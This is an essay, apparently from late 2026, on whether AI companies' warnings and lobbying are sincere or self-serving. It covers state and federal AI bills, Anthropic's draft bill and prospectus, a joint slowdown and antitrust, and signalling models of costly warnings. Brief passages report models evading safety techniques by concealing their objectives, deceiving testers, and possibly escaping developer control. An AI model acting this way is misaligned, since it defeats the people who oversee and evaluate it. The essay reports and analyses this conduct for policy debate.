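In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. A licence is the sort of barrier that David Sacks and Yann LeCun accuse the labs of wanting. But Altman also said that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source developers.

By contrast, OpenAI had argued in a September 2022 paper to European officials that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not a high-risk system in itself, as Time reported in June 2023. Under the draft AI Act, high-risk systems had to meet requirements for transparency and human oversight. A few days after his Senate appearance, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat.

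Both positions are defensible. A model that drafts letters is not very dangerous, and a law can reasonably regulate the bank or hospital that uses it for something risky. Still, OpenAI resisted duties that were about to become law, while nobody had yet drafted the licence it supported.

Two years later OpenAI no longer wanted the licence. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before AI releases would be “disastrous” for America's lead in AI, the Washington Post reported. The administration disliked regulation, so he may have been adapting to his audience.

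### Two bills in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down any model they controlled. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have had little direct effect on most start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta strongly opposed it, according to The Obsolete Newsletter.

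Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked legislators to remove the state's power to sue a lab before any harm occurred, and to drop plans for a new agency. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

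OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and Meta complained about its effect on open-source developers. Neither company asked the state to extend the bill to cheaper models, which they could have done if they had wanted it to burden small rivals.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

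Anthropic gave up little by supporting the law, since it already published safety plans and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation was about 0.02% of its 2025 revenue. It also backed similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company had asked only for transparency because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He argues that strict rules written too early might have forced labs to do pointless tests and miss the real dangers. This argument is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company that would have had to obey the strict rules.

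### Money for the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over state ones, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

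These donations count against the idea that the labs share a single plan. If strict state laws protected large labs from start-ups, Brockman would have been paying to remove his own company's protection. Andreessen Horowitz's spending fits the barrier argument better, since the firm invests in many small companies that strict rules might hurt. But it also opposed laws that exempted most of those companies, so it may oppose regulation in general.

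Brockman's record is more awkward. He co-wrote Altman's call of 30 November 2026 for limits on AI's intelligence and for labs to prove their safeguards before going further, but he had already helped pay for a campaign against a politician whose law required much less of labs. He could reply that he wants national or international limits rather than fifty sets of state rules, but Leading the Future was not campaigning for a limit on superintelligence at any level of government.

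### Anthropic's proposal and its private draft

Anthropic's published proposals exempt small companies. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published the following June, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. It would cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) and either exceed that revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

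Sacks objected to the computing threshold in October, when a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would “eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley”, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was right that 10²⁵ operations no longer cost very much. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so one chip would need about 7 million hours. At $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework would still exempt that start-up, so the effect on small companies depends on whether a law keeps those thresholds alongside the computing one.

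The draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, caused Anthropic more trouble with its allies than with Sacks. A company spokesperson said it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft's details were noticeably weaker than the public version, and Amodei's essay of 30 November was stronger than either.

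| Subject | Public proposals, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Government can block a release that poses unacceptable risks | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the danger is imminent | Government can block training as well as release |
| Outside testers | A public agency, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects | Firms that certify themselves, which the labs may pay | A public agency or firms that it licenses |
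| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI | States may go further in most areas |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the bill made him “viscerally angry” because the court would not also have to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

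The rules on testers were flawed because they let a lab choose and pay its own auditor, so the lab would be tempted to pick an undemanding one. The draft forbade payments that depended on the result, but an auditor who wanted more work could still have a reason to be lenient if it expected the lab to hire someone else after a bad report.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both would override, or preempt, state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Others had proposed preemption before Anthropic. An early version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state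 laws* (2026). OpenAI's proposal, published in June, set out preemption far more fully than the tests and thresholds that the rest of the system would depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a translation of the June proposals for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the risk threshold came from California law, that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without preemption, and that the company wanted to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the wording on preemption.

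The last of his reasons is understandable, because the Trump administration had already punished Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company put its business interests first. The draft does suggest that Anthropic fears its own government, which is a different motive from wanting to burden start-ups. But since Anthropic says its next model might escape human control, it should worry at least as much that officials will act too late as that they will act unfairly.

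Supplying lawmakers with a finished text is a form of influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry shapes government decisions. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy and 9 control of information. The interviews show what experts believe happens, not how often it works. Anthropic's draft combined all three methods, since the evaluators a lab hired might be the only outsiders able to tell the government what was happening inside the lab.

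### Who would pay for Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, labs would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, because an unreleased model can still be stolen or malfunction. Evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank examiners do in banks. The costs would fall on different companies.

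| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internal models | Labs that train many experimental models |
| Outside tests and evaluators inside the lab | Every covered lab, but the smallest would pay the largest share of its revenue |
| A 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps to develop the next | Labs whose models speed up their own research the most |
| No training or release above a set level of ability without matching safeguards | The leading lab first, and developers of open-weight models for as long as the rule lasts |
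| Strict controls on chip exports to China | Nvidia and Chinese labs |

Sacks's charge of “regulatory capture”, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, rested partly on the point that a big lab may sell only one family of models. If an assessment cost $1 million per model, a lab with three models would pay $3 million, while a company that adapted a model for each of 200 business customers would pay $200 million. This would be a strong objection to a law that covered every adapted model, but it has little force against one with the thresholds Anthropic proposed in June, because most companies that adapt models fall well below them.

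The rule on safeguards would restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. Because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, the government might never let a developer release a sufficiently dangerous one. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities “a public good”, according to SiliconANGLE. But as models improve, more of the best ones may have those abilities. The rule would then help the labs keep their prices up, in addition to protecting the public.

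Export controls fit the idea of raising rivals' costs better than anything else in the plan. Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models, and Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls would not cost it any chip sales. Amodei also has a political reason to support them, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would presumably hold that view even if Chinese models were too weak to take any of Anthropic's customers.

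Two other parts of the essay count against Sacks's interpretation. In September, Sacks had accused the labs of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. Amodei now wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that federal law should mainly be “a floor rather than a ceiling”. A company seeking cheap and predictable rules would normally want protection from lawsuits and a federal ceiling. Amodei had opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal law, so the November essay was closer to his earlier public position than the October draft was.

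Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay, published the same day, specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. An unenforced limit would most disadvantage whichever company chose to respect it.

The warnings had not gained the labs much influence by then. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as becoming a “monumental political liability” in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders want an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Any bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

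### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors.

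Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to stop customers from moving to a rival. A lab that switches to yearly releases on its own saves $10 billion a year but loses customers. If all four agree to switch, each saves the same amount and keeps most of its customers. Subscribers might object because they would pay the same price for a product that improves half as fast. But the extra time might let researchers find a dangerous flaw before release, so the agreement could both protect the public and increase profits. Cigarette companies likewise all gained when they stopped frightening each other's customers.

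A slowdown might also preserve the leader's position. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). If a rival is three months behind and every lab then works at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can sell the best model for twice as long.

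A limit on ability instead holds back the leader, at least initially. The leader reaches the limit first and has to stop until its safeguards are good enough, while its rivals catch up. In September Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power that labs use for research or blocking models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. By November he preferred blocking such models, which protects the leader less unless it also has the best safeguards. This is some evidence that he was not simply trying to keep Anthropic ahead.

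Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that AI labs may sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit from the time it gives them to deal with "overhangs" that their rapidly improving models have created. For example, a lab short of computing power could use the time to build capacity and sell more of what it already has.

Under American competition law, a joint slowdown is suspect even if it makes people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to let competitors decide that competition was dangerous. The AI subscribers still have to prove an agreement. A company may lawfully slow down by itself, even after seeing a rival do so, and a chief executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily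 promised anything.

Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together, even when they hope to hurt competitors. Campaigning for a law that slows everyone is therefore legally safer for the labs than agreeing among themselves to slow down. This gives even a sincere lab a reason to do what its critics would call seeking regulatory capture.

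Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Congress already had a suitable bill, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), but the AI bill due for a vote that week concerned the cost of supplying electricity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share safety research, but not to let them agree to delay products.

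### How well the predictions fit each firm

Anthropic has sought more rules than its competitors, and its exemptions for small developers count against the barrier argument. The distraction argument does not fit Anthropic well either, because the company supported several bills that were close to becoming law. But it has twice tried to soften rules that would bind it, first through amendments to SB 1047 and then in its own draft. Its support for regulation seems real but weaker in private than in public, at least until the leak embarrassed it. Its requests on chip exports and open-weight models deserve more suspicion than its requests for audits, because more of the burden would fall on competitors.

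OpenAI's record fits the distraction argument better. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency that did not exist, an international authority that still does not exist, and limits that nobody would enforce. It also resisted parts of the AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and asked for protection from state laws. But SB 1047 addressed catastrophes rather than present harms, so OpenAI seems to have resisted binding rules on both.

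Google also opposed SB 1047. Demis Hassabis has since endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. That principle requires little of Google until governments decide how to enforce it. Meta mostly resisted regulation without warning about extinction. It did not need frightening predictions to lobby against rules it disliked, so lobbying against similar rules by the labs that did warn is weak evidence that their warnings were a tactic.

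Musk's companies fit the distraction pattern best, though not perfectly. Musk has been readier to accept rules about future catastrophes than rules about what his products do now. He supported SB 1047, but his social network X sued California in 2024 over a law on election deepfakes, and xAI sued the state a year later over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2023 he signed a call for a moratorium on more powerful models and founded xAI. Kayser-Bril complains that none of the executives who signed the call observed the moratorium. However, Musk presents the deepfake case as a defence of free speech, and he had warned about AI for years before he owned a company that sold it.

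## How to tell a costly warning from a cheap one

Elon Musk gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 call for a moratorium, so the public learned little from his signature about what he would do. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because speakers can make it without sacrificing anything, whether or not they mean it.

### What cheap talk can still tell people

Cheap talk can be useful, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that its value depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. Two friends choosing a restaurant can believe each other. A lab that would profit from strict rules has a reason to exaggerate a danger, and the government knows this.

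Suppose only the lab can see how dangerous its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely beforehand. The government wants its response to match the danger, while the lab always prefers a response 10 points stronger. If the government believed the exact scores the lab reported, the lab would add 10 to each. The government would learn to subtract 10, the lab would then add 20, and soon nobody could rely on the numbers.

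The government can still believe a vaguer message. It can ask only whether the danger is above or below 30, then respond with 15 if the lab says "below" and 65 if it says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab that sees a danger of 20 would like a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly answers "below". A lab that sees a danger of 50 would like a response of 60, so it honestly answers "above". But if the lab wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, the government would learn nothing even from this answer.

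Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe may give outsiders a rough idea of his view. If his interests are fairly close to the public's, they can conclude that he considers the danger serious, but they can't infer much from the difference between 10% and 25%.

### An act that only some firms would choose

A costly signal is an act that makes a claim credible because an insincere person would not find it worth imitating. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a degree can be such a signal. An employer cannot directly observe an applicant's ability, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough that less able people would not find the higher salary worth the effort, the employer can infer ability from it, even if the students learned nothing useful.

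The same reasoning applies to AI firms. Suppose a warning brings any firm publicity and goodwill worth 10 and costs it 2. Every firm then gains 8 by warning, whatever it believes. A pause in development also brings 10 but costs 30 in lost business. The table compares a firm that places a value of 40 on avoiding the harm through a pause with a firm that is indifferent to the harm.

| | Firm that values the avoided harm at 40 | Indifferent firm |
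|---|---|---|
| Warns | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Pauses | 10 + 40 − 30 = 20 | 10 − 30 = −20 |

Both firms warn, so the warning cannot distinguish them. Only the firm that cares about the harm will pause.

The signal fails if investors and customers reward a pause too generously. If pausing brought the indifferent firm 40 instead of 10, the firm would gain 10 overall, which is more than it gains by warning, so it would pause too.

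A firm that refuses to pause may still be sincere. It may fear the technology but expect a rival to do the same work a month later, and so value the harm avoided by pausing at only 5. Pausing would then leave it 15 worse off, so it would warn and carry on, just like the indifferent firm.

### From 30% to 39%, or to 81%

In practice some firms keep quiet, so a warning is usually some evidence that a firm believes its product is dangerous. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms believe that their product could cause a catastrophe. If we know nothing else about a firm, the chance that it believes this is 30%.

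Suppose that 270 of the 300 believers issue warnings, and so do 420 of the other 700 firms. Believers are then 1.5 times as likely to warn (90% compared with 60%). They make up 270 of the 690 firms that warn, so a warning should raise the estimated chance that a firm is a believer from 30% to 39%.

Now suppose that 150 of the believers pause, compared with 35 of the others. Believers are then ten times as likely to pause (50% compared with 5%), and they make up 81% of the 185 firms that do. Of the 815 firms that do not pause, 150 are believers, so if a firm does not pause, the estimated chance that it is a believer should fall to 18%.

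Six independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the warning, would be enough to raise the probability from 39% to 81%. A firm cannot do this by repeating its warning, because six speeches by its chief executive mostly repeat the same evidence.

These percentages concern what a firm believes, not whether the danger is real. OpenAI gave something up when it withheld GPT-2, but Sam Altman now admits that the fears were misplaced. Judging whether a firm is right requires outside evidence, preferably from testers who gain nothing from an alarming result.

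### Statements against interest

American courts apply a similar test to hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker cannot testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

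In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found cocaine in a man's rented car, and he told them he was carrying it for someone else. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must examine such a confession one remark at a time, because people often mix admissions that harm them with remarks that shift the blame.

An AI company's warnings also need to be judged part by part. Suppose a chief executive says that the company's models can deceive their testers, and that customers should therefore choose a careful supplier. The admission may cost the company sales, but the advice is a sales pitch.

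It can also be hard to tell whether a warning goes against a lab's interest. Apple, Google and Microsoft all wanted to use Mythos, a model described as dangerously good at hacking, even though such an admission looks harmful to the lab. If danger makes AI easier to sell, few warnings about powerful models go against the labs' interest. Admissions of weakness, such as Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, are easier to judge.

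### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

Federal law lets investors who sue over a serious error or omission in a prospectus recover their losses, up to the offer price, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. On Anthropic's $81.34 billion share sale, even a one-in-a-million chance of having to repay it all has an expected cost of $81,340, which would cover many hours of a lawyer's time to add one more danger to the prospectus.

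The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has tried to discourage long lists. Since 2020 it has required companies to add a short summary if their risk section exceeds 15 pages. The risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is about 93 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that long lists are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

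Even so, Anthropic's list is exceptionally long. Mills reports that it contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent section. But Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and hardly anyone thinks its quantum computers might destroy humanity. The length of a list is therefore poor evidence of how frightened a company's managers are.

Mentions of a risk can also spread quickly from one company to another. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings by US public companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of these may fear rivals or criminals who use AI, while others may have copied the wording from other companies' filings.

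*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) measured how much investors can learn from such sentences, using a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by British listed companies. It counted a passage as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any company's report, and as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

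In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% had a mention that counted as substantive. One person checked a sample of the model's work, so the exact share is uncertain. But the general pattern is familiar, since Dyer and colleagues (2017), cited by Jaworski and Sutton, found that American annual reports were growing longer and more repetitive well before companies began to worry about AI.

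### Two readings of Anthropic's prospectus

The journalist Mills called the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of share offerings, and Nolan, another journalist, used almost the same words. But Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger. He noted that it mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice, and concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

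Both readings are reasonable because the journalists compared the document with other companies' prospectuses, which mostly warn about competition, regulation and the economy, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

The sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News. Investors learn from this that some people are worried, but not whether the company's managers agree or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Less than seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reports. If Anthropic had put his sentence or Amodei's estimate in the prospectus, it would have made a much more costly statement.

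Lawyers have an innocent reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because Anthropic can prove in court that people raised concerns but not that the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

The famous sentence is also close to boilerplate by Jaworski and Sutton's standard, because it is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in general and OpenAI or Google could print it almost unchanged. Anthropic was more informative in passages that attracted less attention. It wrote that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

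The law helps explain why Anthropic was more open about what had already happened. A company can mislead investors by describing a past event as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on these grounds because, after finding a security flaw in its social network Google+, the company had told investors that its risks had not materially changed.

A prospectus, however frank, is written for people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies need a second document for the public.

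Mowshowitz noticed a tension between Anthropic's business plan and its warnings, which is a more serious problem than tone. As he reads the prospectus, the core of the plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Elsewhere, Anthropic has warned that AI systems that design their own successors could escape human control. Both risks may be real, but investors still need to know which one the company would accept if it had to choose.

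He also concluded that Anthropic did not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks after filing, Anthropic slowed down alone, though only slightly. So it may have understated to investors how much it was willing to give up for safety, whereas a company using caution to sell shares would be expected to overstate it.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

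Anthropic reasoned that a lab which kept such commitments alone would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. This is the position of the firm that values the avoided harm at 5 instead of 40, and a sincere company could hold it. The Center for AI Safety reported the change in its newsletter, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, and objected that such reasoning creates a vicious cycle in which one lab loosens its commitments, development speeds up, and every lab then has a reason to loosen them further.

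Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. But a company that cared only about marketing could have kept the promise, and the good publicity, until it had to pause. Anthropic probably expected the promise to become expensive soon, and preferred withdrawing it to breaking it. That is more honest than waiting, but it does not make the company look any more willing to bear the expense.

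The withdrawal also makes the company's other promises less believable. Suppose an indifferent firm gains 10 in goodwill by promising to pause one day, and would lose 5 to bad publicity if it later dropped the promise. It would still be 5 ahead, so sincere and insincere firms will both make the promise. A pledge is a costly signal only if the firm would lose a lot by breaking it. A lab could arrange this by depositing a large sum with an outside body and forfeiting the money if the lab trained a model before independent testers had approved its safeguards.

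Anthropic's legal structure allows it to keep a costly promise but does not require it to. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects as well as those of its stockholders, and they are free to choose a costly pause. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Outside shareholders will therefore find it equally hard to make them abandon a promise or honour one.

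Anthropic still relies on its scaling policy when it defends itself. When Jacob Coxon accused the labs in September of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to City AM, the company also pointed to the policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

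Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining a "very substantial" delay (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the pause would have used up half of it. But the company continued its other research, and because it was so short of computing power, it could presumably use the spare chips to serve customers. The delay therefore cost the company less than a complete six-week shutdown would have.

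The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. It also gives estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan for legislation and the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying.

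| Measure | Median delay in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous abilities |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it automates nearly all office work |

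The estimates for the waits assume that labs keep to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, and all the forecasts are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that the 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay, which got more press coverage. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it can end it at any time.

Lifland and his colleagues want AI companies to pause as soon as possible, which may make them more likely to judge smaller steps inadequate. Their estimate also leaves out what Anthropic said the delay was for. If thieves cannot steal the new model, or if it is better behaved, the company may have used the six weeks well even though dangerous abilities arrive almost on schedule.

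Outsiders therefore have to make two separate judgments about the delay. What Anthropic gave up is relevant to what it believes, and the two to three days are relevant to how well the delay protects the public. These judgments can differ because a lab could sacrifice a lot without protecting anyone, or save many lives by giving up very little.

The timing is ambiguous too. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after it sold its shares, so the news cannot have raised the price of the offering. But if the company expected investors to dislike the news, it would also have had a reason to wait until after the sale. The shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement, probably in large part because of rumours about a breakthrough in encryption. If investors regularly rewarded labs for such delays, a lab indifferent to the risks would start announcing them too.

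One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety. This may be a bigger sacrifice than pausing training, because the company can resume training in January but loses those researchers' work on improving its models for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

### “Not a safe AI company”

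On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the same organisation's statement on extinction three years earlier. The new signatories accused his company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

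The signatories included Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in computing. Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. David Krueger, who proposed the 2023 sentence on extinction, also signed, so he evidently thinks that the danger is real and that a company can exploit it.

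Signing a statement against a company also involves little sacrifice. A few of the signatories have founded their own AI companies, but most have nothing obvious to gain. Their variety is more informative than their number, because people who want such different things from AI are unlikely to share a hidden motive. They may also have different complaints. Soares presumably objects to what Anthropic is building, and Verdon to the influence Anthropic would gain over everyone else.

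The specific accusations are easier to check than the conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, takes three from the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026):

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This matches Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is true, but the signatories' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is a stretch, since the Center's own newsletter covered the change at the time.
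- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Its requests over California's SB 1047 support this, but it also endorsed several other bills.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, since a lab can fall short of its own advertising and still be more careful than the others. The signatories singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", and they described its rivals as part of the same race.

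Anthropic had already answered similar criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the company had kept informing the public about risks despite accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. In his November essay, he argued that a leading lab can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices. He wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

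Mowshowitz points out that applicants who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about safety, so rival companies may get a false impression of what attracts recruits. He also argues that Anthropic's success makes its rivals race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He thinks the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

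Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders cannot hold him to this unless the company says beforehand what evidence would change its mind. The company tried to do that in the commitments it withdrew in February.

### Tests for the next warning

Someone who hears a new warning from an AI company can ask five questions about it:

1. Cost: What did the firm give up, and would a firm that did not believe the warning have given up as much? Any publicity, investment or spare computing power that the firm gained in return reduces the cost.
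2. Fit: Would the remedy that the firm proposes prevent the harm that it describes? The maker of Suboxone failed this test when it asked for single-dose packs, because most of the recorded accidents involved one dose or less.
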